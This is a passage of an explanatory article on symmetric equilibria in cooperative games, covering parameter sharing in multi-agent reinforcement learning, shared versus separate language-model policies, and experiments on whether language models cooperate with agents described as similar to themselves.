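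Finding some symmetric equilibrium, good or bad, is easier but still hard if the answer must be very precise. Ghosh and Hollender proved that this problem is CLS-complete for two players, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class CLS (continuous local search). Tewolde and colleagues independently proved CLS-completeness for their wider class of symmetries, but their hardness proof needs five players.

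In both results, an algorithm counts as fast only if its running time grows polynomially with the number of correct digits requested. Gradient descent does not meet this standard, because each additional digit can multiply its running time. But Ghosh and Hollender note that in the two-player case its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. It can therefore find an ε-Nash equilibrium efficiently when ε is, say, a thousandth, but not when ε has a hundred zeros after the decimal point.

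The two-player problem is hard only because of the symmetry requirement, but an opponent can have the same effect. In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) added an adversary whose presence forces two teammates to play alike. They showed that finding an equilibrium is then CLS-complete even without a symmetry requirement. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) showed that network coordination games are hard with neither an opponent nor a symmetry requirement, even if each player has only two actions. The difficulty in those games comes from their compact description.

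Enough symmetry can also make a problem easier. The expected payoff of a shared strategy is a polynomial in its probabilities, and Emmons and colleagues point out that known methods can approximate the maximum in polynomial time if the number of orbits and the number of actions per orbit stay fixed, however many players there are. Tewolde and colleagues prove a similar result for finding equilibria. For thirty interchangeable taxis, the payoff depends only on how many drive to work, so the payoff table shrinks from more than a billion entries to 31. The designer has to choose only one probability.

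## What the result says about trained cooperative agents

Thirty taxis are most obviously interchangeable when the vehicles are identical and the surroundings look the same to each of them, as they might on a factory floor. Identical taxis are also interchangeable in a town with homes on one side and offices on the other, provided they all start in the same place or their starting points are random and favour no taxi. Emmons and colleagues expect interchangeability to be common among virtual agents such as customer-service chatbots, because copies of a program can begin in exactly the same state.

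Even agents with different abilities qualify if the designer has to write their plans before knowing which agent will have which abilities. Suppose one taxi will turn out to be large and the other small, with equal probability either way. Each plan has to cover both cases, so swapping the plans wouldn't change the expected payoff. The paper calls this the veil of ignorance, after John Rawls and John Harsanyi's thought experiment about what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it. The probabilities have to be equal because if one taxi has a 90% chance of being the large one, swapping the plans can change the expected payoff.

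The two robots that need the same resource are behind such a veil. If each is aggressive with probability p when its need is high and otherwise cautious, the team expects 4 if both needs are low, 5 + p if one is high, and 6(1 − p²) if both are. These cases have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average is

5 + p/2 − 1.5p².

This peaks at p = 1/6, which gives the 5.04 reported earlier. The paper's 4.28 comes from valuing the resource at 4 whenever both robots are cautious, but in that case the resource is worth 5 on average if one need is high and 6 if both are.

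If the designer could tell the robots apart, one could be aggressive whenever its need is high while the other always stays cautious, which would yield 5.25.

### Retraining one agent

Suppose the designer keeps one robot on the shared plan and retrains the other. If the retrained robot is aggressive with probability p when its need is high, and the fixed robot with probability q, the team's average is 5 + (p + q)/4 − 1.5pq. Under the shared plan q = 1/6, so the terms in p cancel and changing p does not affect the team's average.

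Emmons and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from a reward. Researchers often train one network that all the agents use, which is called parameter sharing. If this training reaches a symmetric local optimum, retraining one agent while the others stay fixed cannot raise the team's payoff. A natural next step after shared training is to retrain the agents one at a time, but the first retraining will bring no gain, because at least two agents have to change before the payoff can rise.

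They can do so one after the other. The first robot can move to p = 1 without changing the team's payoff, and the second can then raise it to 5.25 by moving to q = 0. A training method that accepts only improvements would never make the first move, but one that drifts among equally good strategies might.

### Small changes to a plan or to a network

This application assumes that training reached a local optimum among mixtures of complete plans, a space too large to search directly for long tasks. With two actions and two possible observations per step, an agent in a ten-step task already has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic plans. The standard model of long cooperative tasks is the Dec-POMDP (decentralized partially observable Markov decision process), in which agents act on their own observations but follow policies that a designer chose centrally for a common objective.

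Networks instead assign a probability to each action at each decision point. This is called a behavioral strategy, and the theorem can fail for strategies of this kind.

Even a single agent can be at a local optimum in the probabilities of its choices at each step without being at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose it first chooses between left, which gives a payoff of 1, and right, which leads to a second choice between payoffs of 0 and 2. Let r be the probability of going right and g the probability of then choosing 2. The expected payoff is 1 + r(2g − 1). At r = g = 0 the agent gets 1, and no small change to r and g improves this, because going right lowers the expected payoff as long as g is below 1/2. But going right and then choosing 2 gives a payoff of 2, so the agent is not at a Nash equilibrium.

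The same behaviour is not a local optimum among mixtures of complete plans, because moving a small probability ε onto "right, then the good choice" raises the payoff to 1 + ε. When behaviour is described step by step, this is a large change, because g jumps from 0 to 1. An agent that remembers everything it has seen and done can produce the same behaviour under either description, but behaviours that are close under one may be far apart under the other.

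Many starting points also lead to the trap. An agent that adjusts r and g by gradient ascent in very small steps ends up going left whenever r + g starts below 1/2, which is true of one eighth of all possible starting points.

In the conference slides, Emmons states the theorem for "normal-form (or extensive-form)" games. Extensive-form games have several steps, and the theorem is correct for them only if a small change means a small change in the probabilities of complete plans. The slides list behavioral strategies as future work.

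A weaker guarantee still holds. Since all agents share the same payoff, we can treat each agent's decision points as separate players on one larger team. The theorem applies to this larger team as long as no agent meets the same decision point twice in one run. At a local optimum of a shared behavioral strategy, no agent can therefore raise the payoff by changing what it does at a single decision point. In the example, changing only the first choice lowers the payoff to 0, and changing only the second leaves it at 1. To raise the payoff, the agent has to change both choices, which is a joint deviation by two players on the larger team.

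Another obstacle arises for robots with continuous controls. Many use a Gaussian policy, in which the network sets the centre and width of a bell curve and draws an action, such as a steering angle, from it. The proof moves a small probability onto one particular action, and Emmons and colleagues point out that a Gaussian policy cannot do this. Suppose angles very close to 0° give a reward of 1, angles very close to 30° give 2, and all others give 0. If a policy is tightly centred on 0°, shifting or widening the curve slightly won't increase the reward, although jumping to 30° would double it.

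Agents that share a network can still play different strategies, as in the example of the numbered taxis. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes index numbers as part of parameter sharing, and *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to let agents take on different roles. When agents have index numbers, each must be treated as its own orbit. The simpler argument for ordinary local optima can still apply, but only if the network is flexible enough to change one agent's behaviour without changing the others'.

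### Shared and separate policies in practice

In teams of language models that share weights, prompts give the agents different roles, as index numbers do in other teams. A model can write code under one prompt and test it under another. Recent experiments have compared sharing weights with training separate weights for each role, and found that the better choice depends on the task.

In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small language models on games, planning, coding and mathematics. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, giving the coder and the tester separate policies instead of a shared one raised accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 20.9% to 24.0%. On the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, where the two roles overlap more, the shared policy did better, with 39.6% against 35.2%. When the researchers swapped two separately trained policies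 on a path-planning task, accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. Agents this specialized are not interchangeable, so they belong in different orbits. Each agent also received a score for its own subtask on top of the team's reward, so their rewards differed too.

Other comparisons favour separate policies, at least by the end of training. In *CocoRNA*, sharing parameters made RNA design slightly worse, possibly because the agents face different subtasks. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained one model to search for information and another to write answers from it. A shared policy did slightly better early in training, but the separate policies overtook it and the gap kept growing.

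Some of this gap may come from how designers train shared policies. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and separate policies in 36 training runs, covering three team structures, three model sizes and two tasks. Separate policies learned faster in nearly every matched pair and usually reached a higher peak. But the training method averaged each output's loss over its length, which gave roles with short outputs a disproportionate influence on the shared weights. When the researchers corrected for length in one run, the shared policy learned almost as fast as the separate ones and reached about the same peak. They trained each setting only once, so small differences may be noise.

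One of these structures comes close to the theorem's setting. Three voters answer a mathematics problem independently, an aggregator produces the final answer, and all four receive the same reward. Even in the version with "separate" policies, the three voters share one set of trained weights. The voters form one orbit and the aggregator another, provided the order in which the aggregator reads the answers doesn't matter.

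These comparisons all measure whole teams' performance, which can be poor even when no member can improve it alone. To test the theorem directly, one could take a shared policy that has stopped improving and train one agent's copy while holding the others fixed.

### Humans, robots and rival teams

Orbits also allow for teams whose members differ. In an assistance game, one or more robots help a human, and each robot's payoff is by definition the same as the human's, although the robots may have to learn what the human wants. With one human and several identical robots, the human is alone in one orbit and the robots can share another. If no small change to the human's strategy or to the robots' shared strategy improves the outcome, then neither the human nor any single robot can improve it alone.

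The guarantee covers the human only if the human's strategy is part of the local optimum. If a designer trains only the robots, around whatever the human happens to do, the human's behaviour is part of the environment. The guarantee then covers only the robots, and the human might still be able to do much better.

Emmons and colleagues extend the theorem to several teams with conflicting interests, such as rival taxi companies. They treat each company as one player who controls all its taxis. If no company can gain by a small change to its symmetric strategy while the others keep theirs, then no single taxi can raise its company's payoff by deviating alone. This follows because each company faces an ordinary common-payoff game once its rivals' strategies are fixed. Learning may never reach such a point, however, because competing learners can keep adjusting to each other's strategies indefinitely.

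### Copies and forgetful agents

Copies that share a strategy also resemble a single agent that forgets its earlier choices. Suppose one taxi makes two trips a day and cannot remember whether it is choosing the first or the second. As in game (b), it earns 2 if it serves both groups and 1 if it makes the same trip twice. It must choose work with the same probability p each time, so its expected payoff is again 1 + 2p(1−p).

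This taxi can choose one policy for both occasions, or it can choose what to do now while taking its behaviour on the other occasion as given. The theorem implies that if no small change to the policy helps, then no change on one occasion alone can help either.

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein studied this kind of problem in 1997, treating the agent on each occasion as a separate self. Jessica Taylor proved a related result in 2016 about agents without memory, and Emmons and colleagues note that their proof resembles Taylor's. The converse also fails for forgetful agents, for the same reason as in game (c).

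Tewolde and colleagues write that there seems to be no sharp distinction between forgetting that one has acted, being one of several copies, and playing symmetrically. They made the connection precise and used it to show that known hardness results for forgetful agents also apply to symmetric teams.

### Meeting a stranger

Agents trained together may later have to work with agents from elsewhere. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two players who each pick a colour. Each player gets 10 if both pick red, 12 if both pick the same colour from yellow, blue and green, and 0 if their colours differ.

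Two copies trained together can easily settle on yellow and earn 12. Another pair, trained separately, might settle on green. Each pair is at a Nash equilibrium, but an agent from one pair gets 0 when matched with an agent from the other. If every pair is equally likely to settle on yellow, blue or green, agents from different pairs choose the same color a third of the time and average 4. The theorem covers a member who changes strategy, not an agent from another pair who takes that member's place.

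A designer who expects the program to be paired with strangers can require it to treat the three better colours alike. If it picks red with probability r and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three, the expected payoff is 10r² + 4(1−r)². Always picking red is now best, with a payoff of 10, but never picking red is also a local optimum, with a payoff of 4. Both are Nash equilibria, and a gradient method that starts below r = 2/7 ends at the second.

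Repeated play removes most of the problem. Each player starts with a random choice among yellow, blue and green. If the colours match, both players repeat that colour. If not, each player either keeps its colour or switches to the other's last colour, with equal probability, so they match in the next round half the time. On average they fail to match in only 4/3 rounds and lose 16 points in total. Players who always pick red lose 2 points per round, so the randomizing strategy is ahead on average from the eighth round. The players follow the same strategy throughout, but they can use what happened in earlier rounds to single out one colour.

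### When the payoffs differ

The theorem assumes that the agents have a common payoff. Agents that share code may not, as when two copies of the same assistant negotiate for a buyer and a seller. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The best shared strategy is always to cooperate, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because either player can gain 1 by defecting alone.

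That calculation assumes the other player's choice stays fixed. If the players are nearly identical programs, a player that decides to defect has reason to expect the other to do the same. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, model this with a similarity level b, the probability that the other player makes the same change. At b = 0 their equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the players can only change together, so only the best shared strategy is an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting from mutual cooperation yields 3(1−b) + b, which is no better than the 2 from continuing to cooperate once b reaches 1/2.

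For two interchangeable players with a common payoff, the best shared strategy is provably an equilibrium at every similarity level b, where b is the probability that the other player copies a change of strategy. If the other player doesn't copy the change, it cannot help on average because the best shared strategy is a Nash equilibrium. If the other player does copy it, it cannot help because no shared strategy is better. A local optimum is also a Nash equilibrium, but a better shared strategy may exist. In the colour game, for instance, "both pick red" is a local optimum among shared strategies and yields 10, but switching to yellow yields 12b on average, which is more than 10 once b is above 5/6.

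The same study tested nine language models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, telling each to maximize its own points. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected essentially every time. When the prompt gave a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the other agent reasons, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of cases, and never at higher scores. The older GPT-4o randomized at every score. The researchers chose most of these models partly for their low cost, and stronger ones may reason differently about copies of themselves.

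All five games in these experiments were mixed-motive, so the experiments did not test the result about common payoffs. They did show that an unfounded claim of similarity can change behaviour. In a further test with five models, the researchers described some similarity scores as coming from random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated these scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.
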